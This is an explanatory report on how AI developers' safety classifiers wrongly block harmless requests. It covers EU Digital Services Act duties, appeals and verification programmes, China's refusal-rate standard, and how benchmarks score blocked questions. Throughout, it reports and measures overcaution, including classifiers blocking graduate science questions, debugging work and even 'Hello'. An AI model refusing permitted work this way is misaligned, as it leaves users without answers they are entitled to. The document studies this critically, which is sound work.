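### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act turned much of this into law. Under the text from the Council of the EU, a service's duties depend on its type. An intermediary service transmits or stores information that its users provide. A hosting service stores that information at the user's request, and an online platform also spreads it to the public. Search engines count as intermediary services too. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties once the European Commission designates them.

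Article 15 requires intermediary services, apart from most small companies, to report on their moderation at least once a year. They must count the measures they took on their own initiative, sorted by type of violation, detection method and restriction. They must also report the number of complaints and reversed decisions, and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated tools. Online platforms must also report, under Article 24, how many disputes went to outside bodies, how those disputes ended, and how often the platform carried out the body's decision.

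Article 17 requires a hosting company to give a user a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes content, stops payments, suspends an account, or suspends the service "in whole or in part", because something the user provided is illegal or breaks the company's terms. The statement must cover the facts the company relied on, any use of automation, the rule and why the content breaks it, and how to contest the decision. Online platforms also send these statements, without personal data, to the Commission's public database.

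Under Article 20, users of online platforms have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and the platform can't leave them entirely to software. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up.

Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. Users pay little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases, but its decision doesn't bind either side. Appeals Centre Europe is one such body, and its *Transparency Report* (2026) lists six services it covers, none of them an AI assistant: Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube.

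Users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms overturned about 30% of them, according to Commission figures reported in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026). The outside bodies reviewed just over 1,800 cases. Users choose which decisions to contest, so the 30% is not an error rate for removals in general.

### What platforms report about their classifiers

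Platforms now report in a common format, which is broken down by content category, country and month, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. The first reports cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the reports of eight large platforms, including their figures for automated moderation, in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. Accuracy here is the share of all items that the system judges correctly.

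| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

The table has no false positive rates, but a reader can work them out if a platform's three figures all describe the same set of items. The number of mistakes for each violating item is

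(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

Dividing the share of all items misjudged (1 − accuracy) by this number gives the prevalence of violating content, which can then be used to calculate the false positive rate.

The formula gives about 0.5 mistakes per violating item for Facebook. If Facebook rounded its accuracy to the nearest percentage point, its system misclassified at most 0.5% of items, so at most about 1% of items were violating. In that case, its false positive rate was at most about 0.02%. The system missed nearly half of the violating content and still scored 100% for accuracy because almost everything it checked was harmless.

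TikTok's figures are consistent only if about 96% of the items broke the rules. In that case, the system wrongly flagged roughly 60% of those that didn't. TikTok may have tested the system mainly on content it had already flagged, which would make the figures a poor guide to its accuracy on ordinary videos.

Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same items. With that precision and recall, the system makes about 11 mistakes for every 100 violating posts, so it could misjudge at most about 10% of all items, but an accuracy of 84% means it misjudged 16%. Snapchat may have averaged results from different systems or countries. YouTube's recall is just as hard to interpret, since a system that caught 0.15% of violating content would be almost useless.

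A legal duty to publish error rates has therefore produced numbers that don't show how often most of these platforms wrongly remove a post. A similar duty on AI developers would achieve little unless it also required them to describe the requests they tested and how they labelled each one.

### How far the reports can be compared

Trujillo and colleagues also checked the reports against about 630 million statements of reasons in the Commission's database, which should count the same decisions. Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest gave similar totals in both for actions they took on their own initiative to enforce their terms. YouTube reported about 30 million such actions on users' content, but the database contained only about 170,000. Snapchat reported 19.8 million, but the database contained 690,000.

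These gaps don't show which count is right. The platforms may have made mistakes, or they may have defined an action differently for each purpose. Definitions of automation caused a similar problem. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports, yet marked none of their statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as made without automation, although it made them almost instantly.

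Very large platforms also have to report accuracy for each of the EU's 24 official languages. Facebook and Instagram did so, but X covered only seven languages, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country. Country figures are of little use to people who speak a minority language, such as Hungarian speakers in Romania.

AI developers would have even more room to count differently. One might count a fallback as a block while another counts only requests that got no answer. They might also differ on whether to count sessions or requests. The common format standardised the columns before platforms had agreed on what to put in them. A format for refusals would first need to define a request, a block and a false positive.

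### Refusal and removal point by point

| Question | Removed post | Blocked request |
|---|---|---|
| Whose speech does it affect? | The user's | The user's question, and an answer the model would have written |
| Did anything exist beforehand? | Yes, the post | The request did, but often not the answer |
| Who could have seen it? | Potentially anyone | Usually only the user |
| Can the user rephrase or go elsewhere? | Yes, but possibly without their audience | Often, by rewording it or trying another model |
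| Does the user get a substitute? | No | Sometimes, from a fallback model |
| Whom could the content harm? | People it targets and people who read it | Mainly people harmed by what the user does with the answer |
| What would restoring it mean? | Putting the post back | Running the request again without the block |

People use models to draft articles, speeches and software, so a blocked request can affect what they say in public. But a journalist who gets no help from a model with an article about nerve agents can still write and publish it. If a platform then removes the article, the journalist also loses its readers.

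How easily a user can go elsewhere depends on what they have lost. A video maker with 100,000 followers can't take them all to another site. Someone with a question about blood tests can ask another model within a minute, but a researcher who needs a capability that only one model has may find no alternative. Rewording a refused request is risky, since the developer may read repeated attempts as an attack on its safeguards.

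When a platform removes a popular post, its readers may notice and object. Hardly anyone besides the user sees a blocked request, so mistaken blocks attract less outside scrutiny, and the public depends more heavily on the developer's own counts.

The privacy of these conversations also hides harmful requests that the classifier fails to block. A person who finds a false accusation about themselves on a platform can report it, but the future victims of an attack that a model helped plan can't report the conversation because they don't know about it.

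A reviewer can read all of a removed post before restoring it, but unblocking a request means approving an answthat nobody has seen. The same reasoning would also apply to anyone else who sent the same words. The developer can limit the approval to one account, but then the appeal is about whether to trust that user.

### Whether a refusal counts as content moderation

The Act's duties to report on removals depend on what counts as "content moderation". Article 3(t) defines it as detecting and acting against material "provided by recipients of the service" that is illegal or breaks the service's terms. This includes making the material less available or visible, and stopping users from providing it, for example by suspending their accounts. Blocks and other safeguards in an AI product fit this definition to different degrees.

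**A blocked prompt** is the hardest case. The user provided the prompt, and the classifier may have stopped it for breaking the developer's terms. Article 17 also covers suspending a service "in part", which could include declining to process one request. But the user can usually still see the prompt, so the developer hasn't made it less available to anyone. Microsoft's *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* argues that Bing's search and generative features don't generally involve content moderation, because users don't provide the content and Bing doesn't host it. It treats prompts like search queries, as inputs that trigger systems to make the service work as intended.

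The narrower reading is probably more natural, since the Act's examples, such as demotion and removal, concern information that other people could otherwise see. But no court ruling settles the point, and a blocked user could reasonably argue from the wording for the broader reading.

Even the broader view might not protect the users with the strongest complaints. Article 17 applies when a company acts because the user's information is illegal or breaks its terms. When a developer blocks a request within its safety margin, its policy may allow that request. The developer could then argue that it owes no statement of reasons because the request was neither illegal nor against its terms.

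A blocked answer falls outside the definition more clearly, because the model wrote it. An answer that quotes the user's uploaded file is a mixed case, but the developer is still withholding the model's output, not the file.

A deleted shared chat fits the idea of removed content well, because the user had asked the company to store the conversation and make it available to others through a link. The model wrote part of it, but the user chose to share that part too. OpenAI's list of moderation actions for 2024 included disabling such links and hiding users' customised versions of ChatGPT from other people, but it did not include refusals.

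**A banned account** also fits the definition if the company bans the user over something the user provided, since Article 3(t) names account suspension as an example. If the only evidence is a series of blocked prompts, the answer depends on the earlier question of whether a prompt counts. A ban for not paying is outside the definition.

For now, developers decide for themselves how to distinguish refusing an answer from removing content. Anthropic accepts in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the Act, and notes that its model training and prompt classifiers also protect users in the aspects that don't.

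### ChatGPT's status under the Act

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the resulting additional duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

The designation is based on ChatGPT's search features. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that these averaged about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to 30 September, more than four times the threshold. Many conversations don't involve a web search, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, consider it unsettled whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. They compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission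 designated for its social network but not for its messaging.

Designation as a search engine under the EU Digital Services Act doesn't by itself give ChatGPT users a right to contest a blocked request. Article 17 applies to hosting services, and Articles 20 and 21 to online platforms, so they don't cover a search engine as such. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that users can challenge some moderation decisions under Article 20, but it doesn't mention refusals.

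The new duties could also reach refusals through Article 34, which requires OpenAI to assess risks from its service and "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a related system, and the Commission can investigate such systems, according to the Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). If a classifier blocked lawful questions about health or elections on a large scale, the Commission could ask whether OpenAI had assessed the effect on users' freedom to receive information. Approved researchers will also be able to request data to study such risks. Article 34 is much better suited to addressing a pattern of mistakes than one person's complaint.

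### Refusal as a limit on access to information

Freedom of expression covers receiving information as well as publishing it. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart" information, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a similar guarantee. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), the legal scholars Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that US free-speech law should protect what AI programs produce. Their argument rests largely on the rights of users, who receive the output and use it in their own speech.

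On this view, a mistaken block matters even though nobody has deleted anything. If a few companies' models become the usual way to look things up, their classifiers will determine which lawful questions people can easily get answered. Microsoft accepts part of this argument, since it tracks how often Bing blocks too much, partly so it does not "unduly limit free access to information".

These rights mainly restrain governments, and Volokh, Lemley and Henderson are writing about government restrictions. But Article 14(4) of the Digital Services Act requires intermediary services to apply their restrictions on users' information proportionately and with due regard to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. Whether it protects someone asking a chatbot a question depends on the same dispute over whether a prompt counts as information the user provides to the service.

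The objection is also weaker when a government is behind the block. Anthropic built its July classifier while US export controls were keeping Fable 5 offline. When that classifier interrupts a user's debugging, the user loses help partly because of state pressure, which has traditionally drawn more suspicion under free-speech law than a company's own choice.

### The case that a developer owes no answer

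A platform that removes a post stops carrying someone else's words, whereas a developer required to answer every lawful question would have to produce its own words, or at least words from a system it built and may be held responsible for. US courts have long been wary of forcing publishers to speak. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court's majority treated a platform's choices about which posts to show in a feed as the platform's own expression. Choosing what a model will write seems at least as expressive as choosing which of other people's posts to show.

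The moral version of this argument is simpler. A chemist who knows how to make a toxin can decline to explain it to a stranger, even one who is probably a student, and the stranger is still free to read about toxins elsewhere. It is hard to see why a company that answers millions of strangers may not also refuse on a suspicion.

The analogy with the chemist is weaker for a company that sells answers. A customer who pays for a model has some claim to the service the company advertised, and a biologist has reason to feel misled if the model refuses most biology questions. The compelled-speech argument also covers only the answer. A developer can decline to explain how a toxin works and still tell the user that a classifier stopped the request. This is one reason hidden interventions are harder to defend than open refusals.

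The argument that a developer owes no answer is therefore a convincing objection to a general right to an answer, but a weak one to duties of openness. The access argument gives good reasons for clear rules, notice and public error rates, because these help people find lawful information elsewhere and show whether a few companies are closing off a subject. It gives much less reason to make a particular developer answer a particular question, especially when another model already will.

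### Which platform duties carry over

| Platform duty | Blocked requests | Shared chats and account bans |
|---|---|---|
| Publish clear rules | Transfers | Transfers |
| Tell the user and give a reason | Transfers, with less detail | Transfers |
| Count restrictions and report error rates | Needs new definitions | Transfers |
| File each decision in a public database | Needs changing to totals | Transfers, without personal data |
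| Handle complaints under human supervision | Needs changing | Transfers |
| Offer an outside dispute body | Poor fit for single requests | Transfers |
| Let outsiders report content and contest the outcome | Doesn't apply | Applies to shared chats only |

Developers can give a reason for each blocked request even when they block a large number. Eight platforms filed about 630 million statements of reasons in six months, or more than three million a day, and a classifier can attach a category to a block automatically. The risk that a detailed reason can help an attacker is a stronger objection than volume. Article 17 already allows for this risk, because it requires reasons to be only "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances".

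Filing every blocked request in a public database would do more harm than good. A removed post was usually public, but a prompt may describe an illness or a company's security weakness, and deleting the names may not hide whose it is. Publishing totals of blocked requests by category, layer and language would give outsiders most of what they need without exposing anyone's questions.

The complaint process needs the most redesign. A person who wants a single answer will usually try another model long before a reviewer replies, and a dispute body with 90 days to decide would be even slower. That person may still want to report the mistake, so the developer could collect these reports, have people review a sample, and correct the classifier for everyone who asks similar questions. If the classifier blocks a user's legitimate work every week, that user needs a decision about their account, which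 a reviewer can make once and apply to later requests.

Bans and deleted shared chats need no such redesign. The user has lost something that existed, the company can restore it, and a reviewer can read the conversation that led to the decision. Developers could give these users the full platform protections, including access to an outside body, whatever the courts decide about prompts.

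## What appeals and transparency reports reveal about mistakes

Anthropic and OpenAI both let banned users appeal, but users whose requests a classifier blocks can usually only send feedback or contact customer support. Anthropic reports how many accounts it bans and how many bans it reverses, but no major developer appears to publish regular counts of blocked requests or of how many were harmless.

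### What users can do about a mistake

When a request to a Fable model is blocked, the user can press "Send feedback". Anthropic says these reports help it narrow its safeguards, but it doesn't promise a reply, and a report doesn't unblock the request. Codex users can run /feedback to report a request that OpenAI wrongly sent to a weaker model.

API customers can also write to support staff. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* invites them to report mistaken blocks and ask about exemptions for research, but much of its advice is about avoiding the classifier. It warns that git commit hashes (identifiers for versions of a program's code) can look like an attempt to hide something, and suggests switching to the older Sonnet 4. OpenAI asks customers with approved security access to contact support if it blocks clearly defensive work. Neither company describes a formal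 appeal that ends in a decision on the blocked request.

Appeals against bans are more formal. People log in with the banned account and fill in Anthropic's form. Members of an organisation that Anthropic has paused can request a review, and anyone who receives a warning can dispute it by email. Anthropic says it will reply, though more slowly than usual after a recent launch.

OpenAI tells banned users that it will review their appeal and respond "as promptly as possible". Its general policy, *Transparency & content moderation*, is less firm. It says the company "may" give reasons for its decision and "may reassess" it after an appeal, but promises to reverse the action if the appeal succeeds. It also warns that OpenAI may act against people who misuse the complaints process, which could discourage some honest users.

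Google also has an appeal form, at least for its coding tool Antigravity. In *Appeal for lifting AG ToS ban* (2026), a user says they were told their account would be active again within 24 to 72 hours, but they were still waiting after more than 90. One post can't show how often Google misses that target.

| Route | What it can change | Is a reply promised? |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback to Anthropic or OpenAI | Later versions of the safeguards | No |
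| Anthropic's API support | Possibly an exemption for a vetted user | No |
| OpenAI's support, for customers with approved security access | OpenAI can investigate the block | No |
| Ban appeal to Anthropic or OpenAI | The account | Yes, without a deadline |
| Ban appeal to Google, for Antigravity | The account | Within 24 to 72 hours, by one user's account |
| Anthropic's verification for security work | Cybersecurity safeguards on later requests | Yes, with a target for most applications |
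| OpenAI's verification for security work | Some cybersecurity safeguards on later requests | A result, but no explanation or appeal |

### Approval in advance

Of these routes, only verification programmes can reliably prevent a professional from being blocked again. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, reorganised in October 2026, has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Red Team Access covers exploit development and authorised penetration tests. Specialized Access covers testing of critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

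Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, but every tier includes Mythos models, so an independent researcher with a paid plan can now apply to use Mythos. This weakens Moussouris's complaint in July that most organisations would never qualify. Applicants still have to prove their identity and meet security requirements, and Anthropic generally keeps their data to monitor for misuse.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, though Red Team decisions are running late because of high demand. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days.

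The two-day target is fast for a background check but slow for an emergency like Hugging Face's, so a company has to join before anyone attacks it. A security firm that helps other companies after a break-in needs a second approval for client work, and that approval takes about another week.

Approval doesn't end mistaken blocks either. Anthropic warns approved users that they may still encounter refusals and blocks on work their tier allows. The programme also changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so the biology classifier could still block an answer to a security researcher at a hospital.

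Decisions under OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak Access, are harder to challenge. OpenAI doesn't allow retries or appeals after a failed verification, and its support staff can't override or explain the result. When OpenAI corrected a technical fault in its verification process, it removed access from the individuals affected. It apologised and called the fault its own error, but told them to reapply with no guarantee of approval.

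Biologists have fewer options. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers", but the programme is open only to selected institutions with service agreements. Before granting trusted access for biology research, OpenAI checks that the applicant's purpose fits their institution's mission, which an unaffiliated researcher can't show. Anthropic has enrolled the first participants in a programme that gives life scientists access to Mythos-class models.

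A wrongly rejected application can cost someone months of useful answers. Neither company publishes how many applications it rejects.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI count

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), part of its Transparency Hub. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. Earlier figures come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and the January edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from the company's rounded counts.

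| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

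Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and the share of appeals that succeeded tripled. These counts fit three explanations. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, its reviewers may have become more lenient, or it may have discovered one large error and reversed thousands of bans together.

Transparency reports reveal little about safety classifiers. Anthropic bans people for breaking its usage policy or terms of service, and for using Claude from a country it doesn't serve. It reports one total for all these bans, so a reader can't tell how many began with a classifier flagging a request as dangerous.

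OpenAI's main transparency page, *Trust & transparency*, lists 126,597 child-safety reports and 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, but gives no figures for bans, appeals or blocked requests. OpenAI does report complaints in the data files it publishes under the Digital Services Act. In those files, it counts warnings as suspensions of service and may count several actions against one piece of content, so the number of suspensions is higher than the number of people who lost access.

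A developer can also reverse mistakes that nobody has appealed. On 5 June 2026, OpenAI restored accounts it had wrongly suspended, and the incident was over in under three hours (Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) preserves the notice). If OpenAI published only successful appeals, these reversals might not appear. Users can't easily tell such errors from deliberate bans. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, support staff told a user whose appeal had failed that OpenAI had banned the account a day before a mass suspension and that specialists had reviewed the case by hand.

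The public has only occasional percentages and vague descriptions of blocked requests. Anthropic gave a figure of under 5% for Fable 5, while OpenAI expected its Codex rerouting to affect "a very small portion of traffic". A reporter asked Anthropic in June to quantify Fable's refusals and got no immediate response, according to *It blocked us at 'hello ' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. The same story describes a single bug report that could cover hundreds of blocks. In it, Mike Famulare, a disease modeller, said the input classifier blocked the first message of nearly every session on one account, even "Hello".

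### Why appeals can't give an error rate

Suppose a developer lets users appeal blocked requests. Its classifiers block 100,000 requests, of which 40,000 are harmless. Users appeal 1% of the mistaken blocks and 0.1% of the correct ones, which makes 400 appeals of mistaken blocks and 60 of correct ones. Reviewers who make no errors reverse 400 of the 460, or 87%, although only 40% of all the blocks were mistaken.

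The two percentages differ because wrongly blocked users were ten times as likely to appeal. With perfect reviewers, the relationship is

reversals ÷ rejected appeals = (mistaken blocks ÷ correct blocks) × (appeal rate for mistaken blocks ÷ appeal rate for correct blocks)

In the example, the ratio of mistaken to correct blocks is 2 to 3. Multiplying it by ten gives 20 to 3, a share of 87%. The developer knows the left-hand side from its appeals, but it needs another source of information to work out either ratio on the right.

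The share of appeals that succeed can also understate the share of blocks that were mistaken. A wrongly blocked user who gets a decent answer from a fallback has little reason to appeal, while an attacker may appeal every time because they have nothing to lose. Each row below describes the same 100,000 blocks, 40% of them mistaken.

| Mistaken blocks appealed | Correct blocks appealed | Appeals | Reversed by perfect reviewers |
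|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 460 | 87% |
| 1% | 1% | 1,000 | 40% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 640 | 6% |

Real reviewers would probably apply the developer's policy, which would add another distortion. Suppose half of the 40,000 mistaken blocks stopped harmless requests that the policy prohibits, such as a toxicologist's routine question. The reviewers in the first row would then uphold those blocks and reverse only 200 of the 460, or 43%. That is close to the true 40% only because two large errors nearly cancel out.

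The same problem applies to Anthropic's bans. If all 42,000 reversals corrected real mistakes and were of bans from that half-year, at least 0.4% of the 11.4 million bans were mistaken. If people whose bans were mistaken were ten times as likely to appeal as everyone else, and reviewers caught every mistaken ban that was appealed, about 133,000 bans were mistaken. If both groups were equally likely to appeal, the number was about 1.2 million. Many people may never have appealed because they had opened hundreds of accounts to send spam or had moved to another chatbot. The published figures give no reason to prefer any of these estimates.

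Appeals help the people who win them, and they help engineers find specific faults. Thirty complaints in a week about the same laboratory protocol, for example, would be a good reason to check how the classifier handles it. But only a random sample of all blocks can show how often blocks are mistaken. Appeals also don't reveal harmful requests that the classifier failed to block, because people who got the answer they wanted have no reason to appeal.

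### What the rules require

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models and commits developers to assess severe risks, test whether their safeguards work and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

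California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. With each new frontier model, developers must also publish any general restrictions on its use and give people a way to contact them, though the law doesn't require them to answer complaints about blocked requests.

The code and SB 53 mainly address harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Neither requires a developer to count the harmless requests it blocks, so a company could comply with both without ever measuring its false positive rate.

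China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, goes further by setting a numerical limit on refusing acceptable questions. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect in November 2025. Under it, providers should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal and "unhealthy" content, and answer all others.

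To test whether a model refuses the right questions, a provider builds two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. Evaluators draw at least 300 questions at random from each bank and check the model's responses by hand. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions from the first bank and no more than 5% of those from the second. The provider has to update both banks at least once a month.

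The questions to be answered cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health. Without the limit, a cautious Chinese company might have its model refuse every question on these subjects. The limit makes the model respond, but the response can still be censored.

Both thresholds appear in an appendix of reference methods, and the "T" in GB/T means the standard is recommended, not mandatory. But the standard supports the registration process for public AI services, so companies have a strong reason to follow it. Its forerunner, TC260-003, already had sections on a bank of refusal questions and on how to assess refusals (TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024)).

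The standard also requires providers to accept user complaints and set a time limit for handling them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sets a deadline for ban appeals on its help pages.

### How a company could game the 5% cap

The simplest way to stay under the cap is to write easy questions. The provider writes its own question bank, so it can ask, for example, for the length of the Yangtze and avoid anything its model tends to refuse. It could also train the model on the questions, although the monthly updates make this harder.

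A model can avoid refusing without being helpful. If it responds to a question about a famine with a paragraph on the importance of agriculture, a lenient evaluator may count that as an answer. The standard's list of definitions doesn't include "refusal", but SecureBio's biology test counts responses like this as soft refusals.

The cap also applies to the average refusal rate across all subjects. The question bank has to cover 13 subjects, so a sample of 300 spread evenly across them has about 23 questions on each. A model could refuse 15 of the 23 questions about ethnicity, answer everything else and still pass, with a refusal rate of exactly 5%.

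A provider can also exploit chance. A model that refuses 7% of acceptable questions overall has about a one in ten chance of refusing 15 or fewer of 300 randomly chosen ones. If the provider draws ten such samples and reports the best, it has about a two in three chance of passing.

The provider of a specialised model can exclude subjects outside the model's field from the questions to be answered, but must then include them among those to be refused. A company could stretch this exemption by defining its medical assistant's field so narrowly that many unwanted refusals count as correct.

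The largest loophole may be that the test can leave out the classifiers. It measures "the model's refusal rate", and the standard defines model-generated content as what the model produces before any other processing. The standard also requires providers to screen users' input with keywords, classifiers or similar tools. If evaluators test the model without that screening, an input filter could block a fifth of harmless questions and the model would still pass.

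Most of these loopholes would close if outsiders wrote the questions, kept them secret and used them to test the finished product, with a separate limit for each subject. Even a weak limit gives a company some reason to measure how often it refuses harmless questions.

A minimum refusal rate for harmful prompts can also conflict with a cap on refusals of harmless ones. If the Chinese thresholds applied to SecureBio's biology prompts, GPT-6 Astra would meet the cap by refusing 4.7% of harmless prompts but miss the minimum by refusing only 82.9% of harmful ones. The easiest way to reach the minimum would be to refuse more of both, which could put it over the cap.

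### A model refusal report

A useful report would present appeals data with the figures needed to interpret it. Anthropic already has much of this information because its API labels most blocks by category. Paying experts to label samples of blocked and unblocked requests is the expensive part.

The developer should print its definitions and labelling rule above the figures, because a shared set of rows isn't enough. Trujillo and colleagues found conflicting numbers in social media platforms' reports that used the same rows. The developer should also report bans in a separate table, broken down by reason.

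The figures below are invented and cover three months. Experts labelled 1,000 blocks in each category, and the total precision is the average of the two categories, weighted by their number of blocks. The experts also sampled requests that scored just below the threshold, and checked 10,000 of the rest without finding a miss. There could still be up to about 15,000 misses among the rest, so recall is between roughly 73% and 90%.

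The 400 reversals make up 87% of appeals, as in the earlier example, but the figures now also show that 40% of the blocks were mistaken. Biology had fewer blocks than cybersecurity but more mistakes, so it is the bigger problem. Because the developer retrained one classifier and moved the threshold of the other partway through, it should also publish the figures from before and after each change.

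| Item | Biology | Cybersecurity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests received | Not split | Not split | 50,000,000 |
| Input classifier blocks | 30,000 | 40,000 | 70,000 |
| Output classifier blocks | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Model refusals | 15,000 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Precision of classifier blocks, with 95% interval | 45% (42–48%) | 70% (67–73%) | 60% (58–62%) |
| Estimated mistaken blocks | 22,000 | 18,000 | 40,000 |
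| Estimated misses just below the threshold | 1,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| Upper limit on other misses | Not split | Not split | 15,000 |
| Answers from a fallback model, including later ones in the same conversation | 300,000 | 400,000 | 700,000 |
| Appeals against blocks | 238 | 222 | 460 |
| Reversals | 220 | 180 | 400 |
| Median time to decision | 3 days | 1 day | 2 days |
| Changes to policy or threshold | Classifier retrained on 6 May | Threshold lowered on 2 June | Policy unchanged |

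## What outside testers can and cannot check

Several outside testers ran Fable 5 in June 2026, and their results show how much of an ordinary benchmark its classifiers blocked. Government testers have had much deeper access to Anthropic's safeguards, but their public findings are mostly about successful attacks, not about harmless requests that were blocked.

### Scoring a question that Fable didn't answer

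When a classifier blocked a test question, the tester could let Opus 4.8 answer it, mark it wrong or leave it out.

Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares models and had access to Fable 5 before launch, let Opus answer and counted the result. Opus took over in about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. The rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but only 2% on Artificial Analysis's test of office work. The 8% depends heavily on how much science the index contains, and it doesn't contradict Anthropic's launch figure of under 5% of sessions.

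Vals AI, another benchmarking company, published scores calculated in two ways. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives both for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 ranked second with 93.18% when Vals AI included Opus's answers, and 94th with 55.56% when it counted every refusal as a failure.

The two scores imply that the classifiers stopped between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions. The lower figure is the difference between the scores, which must come from stopped questions that Opus answered correctly. The upper figure is the share of questions that failed under the strict rule. These are exam questions, so by the harm standard nearly all of those blocks were mistakes.

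The same refusals lowered Fable's average on the Vals Index only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. A buyer who looked only at the index would not have known that the model was almost unusable for graduate science without a fallback.

Agents' Last Exam tests AI agents on long professional tasks. Snorkel AI, which helps fund it, lists a UC Berkeley research centre among the project's leaders. The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, some of which switched to Opus partway through. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable did alone, 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus, and 22.0% overall.

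Those figures are slightly inconsistent, which makes the 35% less certain. If 35% of tasks went to Opus, the overall rate should be about 21.0%, and a rate of 22.0% implies that only about 15% did. The evaluators may have calculated the rates on different sets of tasks.

Tessl, which sells a coding agent, left refused tasks out of its comparison of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. On the 917 tasks that both models completed, Fable averaged 92.9 points and Opus averaged 92.0. Fable refused another 26 tasks that Opus completed. Counting those as zeros would have lowered Fable's average to 90.3, and Opus would have scored higher overall if it averaged more than about 32 on the same 26.

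| Scoring rule | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Count the fallback's answers | What does a customer with fallback switched on receive? | 93.18% on GPQA Diamond |
| Count refusals as failures | What does a customer receive from Fable alone? | 55.56% on GPQA Diamond |
| Leave refused tasks out | How good is Fable at the work it accepts? | 92.9 points on Tessl's tasks |
| Score diverted tasks separately | How much worse are the results when Opus steps in? | 22.8% against 17.6% on Agents' Last Exam |

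All four rules are reasonable, but a tester needs to state which one applies and publish the number of refusals beside the score. Testers could also miscount fallbacks without noticing. Claude Code recorded the switch from Fable to Opus in a separate log event, so anyone who read only the answers would have credited Fable with Opus's answers.

In June, the software security company Endor Labs tested Fable 5 on 200 security-related coding tasks, and the classifiers blocked none of them. The true block rate on similar tasks could still be about 1.5%, but the result shows that Fable did not reject everything connected with security. These tasks were closer to ordinary programming, whereas the complaints came from people who asked about attacks or worked in security.

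### The anonymous test of exam questions

The widely shared count of 43 blocks in 120 questions comes from *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. Its author gives only the site's handle, seconds0, so nobody can check their record or interests. But the questions come from MMLU, a public exam-style test, and the write-up describes the prompt and names the scripts, so someone else could have repeated the measurement at the time.

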